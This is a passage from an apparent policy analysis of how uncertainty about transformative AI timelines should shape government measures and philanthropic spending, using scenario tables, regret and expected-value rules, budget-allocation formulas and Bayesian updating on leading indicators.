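Planners can sort measures by how much they depend on timing without using a model. Sarma and colleagues divide policies into investments worth making whenever AI arrives and strategies that make sense only for particular dates. For governments, the first group includes technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination. These would still be useful if a new kind of AI replaced today's, because they don't depend on a particular technical design. For AI companies, the first group includes safety research, and for research funders, better forecasting and measurement.

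The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that powerful AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce, which assumes that it isn't. Sarma and colleagues don't reject such measures, but they ask decision-makers to state what each one assumes about timing and to plan to review it as evidence arrives.

Two other works reach similar conclusions from different starting points. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a country's strategy for competing in AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues in *Radical Optionality* for building government capacity that suits a broad range of scenarios. LawAI's argument assumes, among other things, a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. The pooled forecast of about a 45% chance by the end of 2036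 easily meets that condition. But the argument still depends on probability, since someone who thought the chance was one in a million would have little reason to pay for the capacity.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, sort policies by what kind of technology AI turns out to be. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) contrasts a future where AI is a powerful but ordinary technology that people continue to control with one where it becomes a superintelligence that people may be unable to control. The table combines the two ways of sorting.

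| When the measure helps | Examples | What can go wrong otherwise | Who sorts it this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every scenario | Technical experts in government, early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Money spent here isn't available for other needs | Both |
| If powerful AI comes soon | Strict safety requirements now | High compliance costs protect large companies from new rivals | Sarma and colleagues |
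| If it comes late | Waiting for visible job losses before acting | Workers have no protection if losses come suddenly | Sarma and colleagues |
| If AI could escape control | Licences to build powerful models, bans on releasing them openly | A few companies gain more power, and many products share the same flaws | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| If AI stays an ordinary technology | Open release of models, wide access for defenders, several competing regulators | A superintelligence becomes harder to control | Narayanan and Kapoor |

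The last two rows conflict because a government cannot both ban open release and promote it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between them is unlikely to work. They recommend pursuing the measures in the last row cautiously and staying ready to change course. That advice works for choosing the number of regulators, which parliament can change later. It is less convincing for open models, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

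In the minister's scheme, the income support belongs in the first row and the retraining in the third. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI automated a broad range of mental work quickly, comparable new jobs might not appear soon enough for retraining to work. The minister could therefore build the income support first and treat the retraining as a bet on gradual change.

### Whether early preparation is the safer mistake

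People who favour early action often argue that preparing too little for AI would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe what could happen in each case. If transformative AI came in the early 2030s and governments were unprepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulation could be chaotic. If it came in 2050, governments that had prepared in the 2020s would have spent money early on testing, monitoring and skilled people, all of which they could still use.

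But money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Badly designed rules can also favour established companies over start-ups, discourage open-source development and prevent people from using AI to defend themselves. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Sarma and colleagues also observe that someone can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

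The argument is much stronger for general capacity than for strict rules. Testers and experts remain useful if AI is late, but strict rules score zero in the slow scenario in the cabinet's table, 80 less than waiting. In the fast scenario, waiting scores 170 less than strict rules. If only those two scenarios were possible, adopting the rules early would beat waiting whenever the fast one had a chance above 32%. The threshold is below 50% because the losses are unequal, but the cabinet still needs to estimate how likely the fast scenario is.

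### Are the probabilities good enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply such estimates for the gravest risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters can justify a probability in only three ways: by counting similar past events, as car insurers do; by working from a reliable model, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes; or by using personal judgement. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no reliable model, so forecasters can rely only on judgement.

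Those judgements can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the chart of results.

Forecasters' past accuracy can't show whom to believe, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster could exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet reliably showing that the other is better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

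Such errors can determine whether a policy seems worth its cost. Suppose rules that cost $5 billion would prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. The rules are worth $10 billion if the chance of the catastrophe is 1%, but only $100 million if it is 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

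They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, particularly for lower-stakes decisions such as preparing for economic disruption, so their objection is narrower than the title suggests. The 25% chance that AI will pass an office-work test by 2030 and the minister's forecast of job losses are both forecasts of this kind. The objection does apply to the score of 120 for early rules in the fast scenario, because much of that value must come from disasters that the rules would prevent. The cabinet should therefore be wary of choosing early rules over capacity on the basis of a seven-point difference that depends on that score.

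Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique and long-term events can be useful for policy because they complement scenario planning and let others hold forecasters to account. The accountability argument is convincing for questions that resolve within a few years, but it doesn't address how hard it is to score forecasts of very small risks.

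A reader of the original essay made a better reply, that the uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims too. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

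Probabilities still matter to the decision even if ministers refuse to use them. A cabinet that accepts the scores in the table and chooses capacity over early rules is acting as if the chance of fast progress were below 19%, or as if it cared about something besides the average result. It is better for ministers to discuss openly which of these they mean.

### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor would have governments invest in resilience (the capacity to deal with harm when it comes) rather than calculate expected value. They oppose extraordinary intervention, which the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) defines as measures that take effect before anyone has demonstrated harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the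 stronger the justification it needs.

A licensing law passed by parliament has the first two features but not the third. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such restrictions to become harsher over time. Rivals can match the leading models within months, so a government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to restrict more and more models. Nuclear weapons were easier to restrict because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and AI has no equivalent.

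Resilience means protecting the things attackers would target. Governments could pay for AI-assisted cybersecurity testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and could guard against biological attacks by improving the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. These measures would also help against attackers who didn't use AI. The history of computer security gives this approach some support. Software that finds security flaws faster than any person has been freely available for years, and defenders have made it one of their main tools. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

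The approach depends on governments doing ordinary work well, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government often doesn't. Resilience requires new laws, money, and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company by decree. They note that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both sides agree on, such as transparency requirements and legal protection for safety researchers.

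This weakens the case for capacity in the cabinet's table, where its steady 50 assumes that the government succeeds in building it. If there were only a 60% chance of that, and a failed attempt were worth nothing, its expected value would fall to 30, below that of waiting. Early rules might also fail, so the cabinet should apply the same test to every option. Resilience also helps less against harms that nobody could recover from, which are the harms that lead some people to favour restrictions.

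### Ord's objection to minimising regret

Toby Ord criticises another kind of caution, choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists this among 14 mistakes. In the full conversation, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that if transformative AI arrived while a publisher was typesetting his next book, he would wish he had done something quicker. But he thinks the fear of feeling like a "chump" is a poor guide, because a slow project can be so much more valuable than a quick one that it is still the better choice after allowing for the chance that AI comes first.

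Ord says it isn't unusual for a slow project to achieve ten times as much as the quick alternative. He gives a 20% chance of AI arriving within five years. If the quick project is worth 1, and the slow one is worth nothing if AI arrives that soon, the slow one is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, on average. Even with a 50% chance of being too late, it would be worth 5.

The formal regret rule supports Ord's conclusion here. Choosing the slow project loses 1 if AI comes first, while choosing the quick one loses 9 if it doesn't, so the slow project has the smaller maximum regret. The feeling Ord describes is lopsided because people vividly imagine wasted work but hardly notice the larger project they never tried.

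The formal rule goes wrong when the two projects are closer in value. If the slow project is worth only 1.5 times as much as the quick one, its expected value is 1.2, still higher than the quick project's 1. But its maximum regret is 1, compared with 0.5 for the quick project, so the rule picks the quick one. It would pick the quick one even if AI had only a 1% chance of coming first. Here Ord's objection is right, at least for one person choosing among many possible projects.

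A government is in a different position because it chooses once for everyone, and the people who lose their jobs in the fast scenario get nothing from the savings it would have made in the slow one. It may reasonably accept a lower expected value to avoid a very bad result. Ord doesn't want governments to bet everything on the most likely date. He compares them to a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which would take years. The same reasoning favours combining measures for early and late dates over searching for a single measure that suits every date, provided the government can afford the combination.

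A cabinet that fully accepted both objections would have trouble choosing a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor reject multiplying uncertain probabilities by uncertain harms, and Ord rejects the leading method that doesn't use probabilities. Of the three rules, that leaves only choosing the policy with the best worst case, which depends even more on which scenarios are listed.

### What the word "robust" can hide

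Changing the list of scenarios can change which policy is most cautious. Suppose the ministers decide that recent progress has made the slow scenario too unlikely to include. The strict law is then best under all three decision rules: it has the highest expected value, no regret in either remaining scenario, and a worst result of 60, compared with 50 for capacity.

Adding an option can have a similar effect on the regret rule. A total ban on advanced AI, for example, might score 150 in the fast scenario, −100 in the middle one and −200 in the slow one. Even if no minister supports the ban, including it means that capacity falls 100 short of the best option in the fast scenario, so capacity's largest regret rises from 70 to 100. The largest regret for early rules stays at 80, so the regret rule switches from capacity to early rules.

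An online exchange in *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* addresses the complaint that scenarios are chosen arbitrarily. The reply is that wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, and that researchers have methods for finding the scenarios that matter, though these still involve judgement. Searching thousands of combinations of the unknowns for those in which a plan fails is less arbitrary than picking three stories in a workshop. But somebody still has to decide how far each unknown can vary, and futures outside those ranges are never tested.

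The label "robust" can also be used to defend measures that achieve very little. A leaflet about AI for every household might score 5 in all three scenarios. It would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test of being helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind it proved wrong. It would fail Lempert and Popper's definition, which requires a robust action to do a reasonable job compared with the alternatives. Officials who drop that comparison can describe almost any cheap and uncontroversial measure as robust. Narayanan and Kapoor call their preferred measures "no regret" policies, which invites the same confusion. General capacity helps in every scenario, but it has a regret, in the formal sense, of 70 if AI comes fast.

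People who recommend an investment may also benefit from it. Sarma and colleagues list the evaluation of AI systems among the investments worth making in every scenario, and they name RAND, their employer, among the organisations whose work funders should expand. The recommendation is probably right, since every other proposal here depends on knowing what AI can do, but a minister should still get a second opinion from someone who would not receive the funding.

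A minister who proposes a robust option should therefore have to state what it gives up in each scenario. For general capacity, the loss is 70 points if AI comes fast, 10 in the middle scenario and 30 if progress is slow. The 70-point loss is large enough to justify drafting the standby law while the laboratory is being set up.

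## Dividing a funder's money across possible futures

The cabinet has to settle on one policy for powerful AI, but the foundation can split its $100 million among several projects and accept that some will be useless. Cari Tuna, who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, values this freedom and points out in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that governments must justify their decisions to voters and companies answer to shareholders. A foundation can back many projects that may fail, because one great success can make up for the rest.

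A grant's effect also depends on what other funders do. The tenth team advising parliament on AI probably achieves less than the first did. Foundations can also choose when to spend, whereas ministries often lose any money they don't use within the year.

### A rule for splitting the budget

The forecasters have given the foundation a probability for each scenario, but it also needs to estimate its leverage in each one, meaning how much good an extra dollar would do there. Suppose the board judges that, if all three scenarios had equal budgets, an extra dollar would do three times as much good in the fast AI scenario as in the slow one, and 1.5 times as much in the middle scenario as in the slow one.

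Returns diminish logarithmically when each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so that going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. If the foundation spends *x* on a scenario with probability *p* and leverage *L*, the expected benefit is *p* × *L* × ln(*x*), and the next dollar adds *p* × *L* ÷ *x*. The best split is the one where the next dollar adds the same amount in every scenario, since otherwise the board could gain by moving a dollar from one to another. Each scenario's spending must therefore be proportional to its probability times its leverage:

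share of the budget = (probability × leverage) ÷ (sum of probability × leverage over all scenarios)

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Probability × leverage | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.30 |
| Amount | $43.5m | $39.1m | $17.4m |
| Amount if leverage in the fast scenario is only 1.5 | $27.8m | $50.0m | $22.2m |

The foundation's first choice for the fast scenario is to fund the policy team, for the middle scenario to train specialists, and for the slow scenario to keep the money for later.

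If returns don't diminish, the board should give everything to the scenario with the highest product. That is the fast scenario if its leverage is 3 and the middle one if its leverage is 1.5, so changing one doubtful guess would move the whole $100 million. With logarithmic returns, the same change would move only $15.7 million. Board members who disagree about which figure is right can still agree to spend at least $27.8 million on the fast scenario, $39.1 million on the middle one and $17.4 million on the slow one.

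Using the wrong figure for leverage also makes little difference. If the leverage is really 3 and the board splits the money as if it were 1.5, the board does as much good as a perfect split of $94.5 million would have done.

If the chance of fast progress is 40% instead and the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, the fast scenario's share rises to $60.6 million at a leverage of 3. At a leverage of 1.5, the split exactly matches the table's first row of amounts. A board member who thinks fast progress is likelier than the forecasters do can therefore vote for the same budget as one who thinks money does more good in that scenario.

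### What the rule depends on

Under logarithmic returns, every scenario gets some money, because the first few dollars do an enormous amount of good. Real projects, however, often need a minimum amount to achieve anything, such as enough to hire a teacher for a training programme. The exact form of diminishing returns has little effect on the split unless returns are nearly constant. In a model of when funders should spend, Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guess that research progress rises with spending to the power of 0.3. Applying that power to all three scenarios gives the fast one $46.9 million, the middle one $40.4 million and the slow one $12.7 million. With a power of 0.9, the fast scenario gets $74 million, the middle one $26 million and the slow one almost nothing.

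The rule also assumes that nobody else is spending. Suppose other funders already spend $500 million on the fast scenario, $300 million on the middle one and $100 million on the slow one. The board should then apply the rule to everyone's money together. Of the $1 billion total, the fast scenario's proper share would be $435 million, which it already exceeds. The foundation should therefore give it nothing and put $46 million into the middle scenario and $54 million into the slow one, even though the fast scenario still has the highest product of probability and leverage. (A board that counts other funders' money in this way must not also raise a scenario's leverage because few people work on it, or it will count the same fact twice.)

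Finally, the rule treats each project as useful in only one scenario. Some are useful in several, such as the security research that helps in almost all the theories of victory Delaney and colleagues compared. If such research is half as effective in each scenario as a project designed for it, spending the whole $100 million on it would be like spending $50 million on every scenario at once, which is more than the specialised split gives to any of them. A general project can therefore be less effective than a specialised one in every scenario and still be the best use of the money. But it has to help in all of them, and few projects are even half as useful if AI is 20 years away as they are if it arrives in 2029.

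### Whether money does more good if AI comes early

The board guessed its leverage figures, but there are good arguments for a high figure in the fast scenario. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so each person adds more. Work aimed at the next few years can deal with known companies, known systems and officials already in their posts. Society is also least prepared for an early arrival. Toby Ord accepts these arguments in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, and adds in *Broad Timelines* that the advantage of working while a field is small can outweigh the chance that a project finishes too late.

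The main argument for later arrival is that fields, organisations and people grow. In 2009 Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can to encourage others to give much more to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago Ord had not heard of AI governance as a field, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

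These examples show what early money can do, but their supporters picked them because they succeeded. A fair estimate of growth would also include the student projects that closed after a summer.

Politics and the AI industry will also change during a longer wait. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, and different companies may lead in AI. Work tied to today's ministers and executives will have lost much of its value by then. Cook and Corlouer guess that influence over AI developers loses half its value in under three years, while research loses only about 3% a year.

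Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to weigh these arguments. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and considers two ways of doing good:

- **Preventing a takeover by AI:** the benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens.
- **Improving the future in other ways**, such as preventing AI-assisted coups: the benefit is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

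People who favour early scenarios tend to leave out one term in the first formula, the value of a future without a takeover. Forethought estimates that such a future is worth 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, largely because a very fast transition could leave a few people with most of the power. Work on the 2027 scenario therefore has to reduce the risk by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much to do equal good. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might well achieve that, but funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully without time to train people or build organisations. More time also lets resources grow. The effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its money and careers and funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow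 to between two and six times their 2027 level by 2035.

Forethought concludes that money for preventing takeover probably does most good if AI arrives towards the end of the next two to ten years, and that work on improving the future in other ways does most good if AI takes more than ten years to arrive. But it presents this as a rough note, and the estimates rest on debatable judgements. It values the 2045 future less than the 2035 one mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence over it. A reader who doubts that would assign higher leverage to late arrival.

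A leverage of 3 in the fast scenario looks hard to defend. The foundation has plenty of money for its size but no researchers of its own who could start immediately, and a policy team for a country of 10 million workers may struggle to use $43.5 million well in four years. A figure closer to 1.5 seems more reasonable, unless the board already knows a strong team that lacks only funding.

### Hedging, betting and specialising

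Ord distinguishes hedging against AI arriving early from betting on it. Hedging means giving early scenarios somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for them, while betting means acting as if AI will come early. In the foundation's case, the fast scenario has a 25% probability, so giving it 28% of the money would barely be a hedge, giving it 43% would be a strong hedge, and giving it everything would be a bet.

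He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge much more. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may now be betting rather than hedging, but he isn't sure because nobody can easily see the whole portfolio. This is a serious problem for a funder. The example with $900 million of other people's money had a clear answer only because the amounts were known, and funders rarely label their grants by when they expect AI to arrive.

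Ord proposes that people specialise within a shared portfolio. He thinks governments and the AI safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but no individual has to cover them all. Someone well placed to achieve something this year should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it. In his view, it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

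This advice suits the foundation's grantees better than the foundation. A policy team works best if it concentrates on the next few years, and a training programme can ignore those years, provided that somebody above both checks the balance between them. Several large funders without a common plan could all specialise in the same popular scenario, each assuming that the others had covered the rest. They could easily reduce this risk by telling one another, even privately, roughly how much they spend on each range of dates.

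### Coefficient Giving's billion dollars

Coefficient Giving is the clearest case of a large funder changing its plans because AI may arrive soon. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

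The head of this work gives two main reasons. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, possibly within a few years, and her own estimate has also moved earlier, partly because AI has improved at coding and AI companies' revenue has grown. She remains uncertain, and thinks most of the grants would be worth making even if transformative AI took much longer.

The other reason is that Coefficient Giving expects new donors, though it doesn't know how much they will give or when. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years, and it prepares them to use the later donations well. This argument partly holds whenever transformative AI arrives. Suppose a funder has $100 million for two equally important periods and expects others to add $60 million in the second. It should spend $80 million now and $20 million later, so that both periods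 get $80 million. But if the new donors never appear, the second period gets only a quarter as much as the first.

In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across a range of possible arrival dates. This resembles Ord's shared portfolio within a single organisation, since one team can ignore the long term while the others plan for it.

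The announcement doesn't give the team's budget, the probabilities Coefficient Giving assigns to different dates, or the share of the $1 billion meant for each date. Outsiders can't tell whether the funder is hedging across dates or betting on one. A large grant may also be useful for several dates. For example, Coefficient Giving recently gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). That research could be useful in 2029 or in 2040.

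Coefficient Giving's plans also changed quickly. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, Alexander Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations instead of enlarging old ones. He described a diversified approach, with support for work that seems good across many futures. Within months, total AI giving was on track to be nearly three times the previous year's.

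According to the same letter, Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to divide its money so that the last dollar does about equal good in every area, which is the condition behind the allocation rule. Berger now wants to pay less attention to such comparisons. Many of its best grants went to organisations that didn't exist until its staff found a founder, so a board that only compared existing proposals would never have made them. These grants turned out to be far better than the last ones Coefficient Giving was willing to fund.

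Coefficient Giving says that the main limit on its impact is now staff time. A funder in this position can still use the allocation rule by dividing staff hours instead of dollars. Setting up a team to prepare for AI arriving early may then matter more than the team's budget. To save staff time, Coefficient Giving now typically requires approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated the grant. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Faster approval is valuable if AI comes soon, but it leaves less time to notice a bad grant.

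### Foundations outside AI safety

Most foundations fund schools, health or work with poor communities, and few have a view on when transformative AI will arrive, even though it could undo their plans. Forster and Iyer (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping the World*, warn that education funders may be training people for jobs that will no longer exist. They urge foundations to ask which assumptions in their strategies AI has made false, and what early signs would show this happening.

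Some foundations have started responding to AI. Porticus and Laudes Foundation invited outside bids to analyse how AI affects their grant programmes. The Kauffman and Ford foundations have created AI fellowships, and the MacArthur Foundation is developing a strategy for the whole organisation. Ten foundations together pledged $500 million to Humanity AI, a coalition that wants to keep human needs at the centre of AI's development. Another group, including the Gates Foundation, pledged $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help workers such as public defenders and social workers.

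Forster and Iyer advise foundations professionally, so they stand to gain from more of these reviews, but their advice is sound. Most of their examples lack a range of dates. According to the pooled forecast, transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive before the end of a 15-year programme that starts now. A funder running such a programme could plan for this without a theory of AI risk. It could take the ministry's scenarios, consider how each would affect the people it serves, and divide its budget for the later years accordingly.

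### Spending now or later

The foundation also has to decide how much to spend in 2027. Suppose that money left over when transformative AI arrives is useless. The pooled forecast gives about a 6% chance of transformative AI arriving during 2027, if the probability rises evenly. A dollar invested at 5% would become $1.05, but with only a 94% chance of being usable, it would be worth about 99 cents on average. At 8.5%, the long-run return on American shares that Cook and Corlouer use, it would be worth about $1.02. The investment return and the risk of losing the use of the money nearly cancel, so the decision depends mostly on what the money would buy.

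Cook and Corlouer's model makes that explicit. In its simplest form, it has three equations:

- change in money each year = *rM* − *x*
- change in research each year = *x*^η
- chance of success if AI arrives now = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*l*(*R* − *R*₀)))

Here *M* is the money left, *r* is the return on it and *x* is spending. *R* is the accumulated research, and η is the exponent that makes returns diminish. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as *R* grows, rising fastest around *R*₀, where success is as likely as failure, and *l* sets how steep the curve is there. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over all the dates at which AI might arrive. The full model adds influence over AI developers, which fades and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

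The table shows the average share of their capital that funders should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| How hard it is to make AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

(The figures are approximate, and Cook and Corlouer give slightly different ones elsewhere for the hard cases.)

Earlier arrival always calls for faster spending, but greater difficulty can call for either faster or slower spending. When safety is hard and AI is near, funders should spend quickly because there will be no later chance. When safety is hard and AI is far off, a little research achieves almost nothing, so it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the point where extra research makes a large difference. At the time, funders concerned with AI risk were spending at most 3% of their capital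 a year. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan did 39% better with a median arrival date of 2030 and medium difficulty, but less than 2% better with a median of 2050 and hard safety.

Cook and Corlouer consider the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research that would happen without these funders. It has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The figure for wealth available to effective altruism is now especially out of date, because more than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after publication. The collapse also shows a risk to anyone who plans to save, because such models assume smooth returns and a real fortune can be lost within a week.

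*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which all donors decide together once a decade and money left after AGI still has some value. It also finds that earlier arrival means faster spending. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimates what a funder gains by correcting a mistaken date. Moving from near certainty about a medium timeline to near certainty about a short one, and spending accordingly, improves the result by 40%, compared with 20% for the opposite correction. This supports a moderate hedge towards early arrival, though Cook's estimates come from the same model and much the same guesses.

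These models treat funders as a single group, but real funders react to one another. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) studies a philanthropist who must consider how their own spending affects when others spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) analyzes two funders of the same cause, one more patient than the other. In the simplest outcome, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything later. Even a small difference in patience is enough to cause this split. The impatient funder has an advantage because it can spend quickly, knowing that the other will take over.

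A funder that expects AI soon behaves much like an impatient one, so Trammell's result suggests that funders could specialise without any agreement. Coefficient Giving could fund work over the next few years while a foundation that expects AI later saves its money. But Trammell's model has no date after which money stops being useful. If AI arrives in 2029 and money stops being useful then, the foundation will have saved its money without helping anyone.

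Trammell also gives a formula for someone spending alone. If benefits rise with the logarithm of each year's spending, the best share to spend each year equals the discount rate, whatever the return on investments. With the 6% yearly chance of AI's arrival as the discount rate, the foundation would spend $6 million in 2027. Cook and Corlouer's 2040 column, the closest to the pooled median of 2038, gives 8% to 18%, or $8 million to $18 million. Their figures are higher partly because research lasts, so a discovery in 2027 still helps in 2035, whereas in Trammell's formula each year's spending benefits only that year.

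The policy team and the specialists are closer to Cook and Corlouer's case, because knowledge and trained people last. With a leverage of 3 in the fast scenario, the foundation would spend $43.5 million on the policy team over four years and $39.1 million on training over eight. That comes to about $16 million a year at first, near the top of their range. With a leverage of 1.5, it would start at about $13 million a year and keep $22.2 million in reserve. The board can reasonably start with the lower figure, because it can add to the policy team's budget in 2028 but can't recover money it has already spent.

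## Choosing signs to watch and revising the plan

The foundation's board can raise the policy team's budget in 2028, but it needs a way to tell by then whether fast progress has become more likely. The minister and the cabinet need one too. Most news about AI won't help them, because it would have appeared in any of the scenarios.

### What makes a sign worth watching

A good indicator is an event that is likely in one scenario and unlikely in another. The release of a more capable model next spring is a poor indicator, because companies will almost certainly release one even if progress is about to level off. A regulator's decision to let insurers settle claims without a human signature is a good one, because it is much more likely in *fast replacement* than in the scenario where employers keep their staff.

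The sign must also come early enough to act on. A jump in unemployment among office workers would answer the minister's question, but a scheme begun after it would open two years late. If the ministry does the groundwork in 2027 and finishes the scheme in 2028, the scheme will open on the same date as if the minister had ordered all of it now, so waiting until December 2027 for a sign would not delay it.

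An indicator should also be hard to game. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public chatbot ranking but released a substantially different model. They rate trends in computing power and investment as much more robust signals. But those trends measure the inputs to AI development, and the minister needs to know the results.

### What a sign is worth

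Suppose the cabinet's sign is that AI agents complete a quarter of the foundation's secret office projects by the end of 2027. Forecasters give this an 80% chance if progress is fast, 40% in the middle scenario and 10% if progress is slow. Bayes' rule turns those figures into new probabilities:

new probability of a scenario = old probability × chance of the sign in that scenario ÷ overall chance of the sign

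| | Fast | Middle | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 25% | 45% | 30% | 100% |
| Chance of the sign in that scenario | 80% | 40% | 10% | |
| Chance of both | 20% | 18% | 3% | 41% |
| New probability if the sign appears | 49% | 44% | 7% | 100% |
| New probability if it doesn't | 8% | 46% | 46% | 100% |

Because the sign has a deadline, the cabinet learns something whether or not it appears. If the deadline passes without the sign, the chance of fast progress falls to a third of what it was.

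The cabinet can calculate the value of waiting for the sign from its payoff table. If the sign appears, early rules are the best option, with an expected score of about 85. If it doesn't, waiting is best, with about 58. Weighting these scores by the 41% chance that the sign appears and the 59% chance that it doesn't gives 68.75, compared with 57 for passing early rules now. Waiting for the sign therefore adds 11.75 units before subtracting any loss from delay, and is worthwhile only if that loss is smaller. Knowing for certain which scenario was coming would add 24 units, about twice as much.

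Rules passed in 2028 would prevent less harm than rules passed now. If the delay lowers their score only in the fast scenario, the cabinet should still wait as long as late rules score more than about 61 there, compared with 120 for rules passed today. The standby law also makes the sign less valuable, because that law already has an expected score of 64 and waiting for the sign before choosing would add only 4.75.

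These results depend on the forecasters' three percentages. Given how far forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores, they may also underestimate how often the sign would appear in the slower scenarios. If the chances were really 80%, 60% and 40%, the information would be worth only 5 units. With 30%, 25% and 20%, it would be worth nothing, because early rules would be the best choice whatever the testers found.

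A planner who watches several signs can easily count the same evidence twice. A second, independent sign with the same percentages would raise the chance of fast progress from 49% to 68%. But if the second sign were another test of much the same skills, the chance should hardly change.

### Finding the questions

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding such signs, called a *conditional tree*. An interviewer asks an expert which event, by a given date, would most change their forecast on the main question. The expert estimates how likely the event is, then forecasts the main question both for the case where it happens and for the case where it doesn't. Each case becomes a branch, and the interviewer repeats the exercise on both.

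The chance of a yes to the minister's main question is 19.5%. Suppose an expert says the most informative event to watch for is the insurance regulator dropping its requirement for a human signature by the end of 2027, and gives that a 30% chance. If it happens, the expert's estimate of the chance of heavy job losses rises to 40%. Otherwise it falls to about 11%. Because these estimates are well above and well below the minister's 20% threshold, the ministry should follow the regulator's plans closely. For the case where the requirement is dropped, the interviewer might next ask what would show that insurers were using their new freedom.

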